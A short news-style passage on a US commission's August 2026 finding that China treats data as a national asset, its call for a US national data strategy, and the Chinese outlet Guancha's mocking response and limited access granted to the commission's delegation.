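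In August 2026 influence was visible in both directions, though there was little sign of alarm in China. The commission reported that China was treating data as a national asset, which might give it an advantage in the AI race. Kuiken said the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy for the United States. Guancha accused the commission of hype, under a mocking headline in which the Americans complain that China has every advantage and that they must have the same.

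Kuiken had just led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and he complained that the Chinese side had not granted many of the meetings the delegation requested. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology whom Guancha quoted, said Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator. He thought Beijing saw risk and little benefit in letting technology executives speak candidly to the commission. Without those conversations, the commission has to rely more on published plans and speeches.
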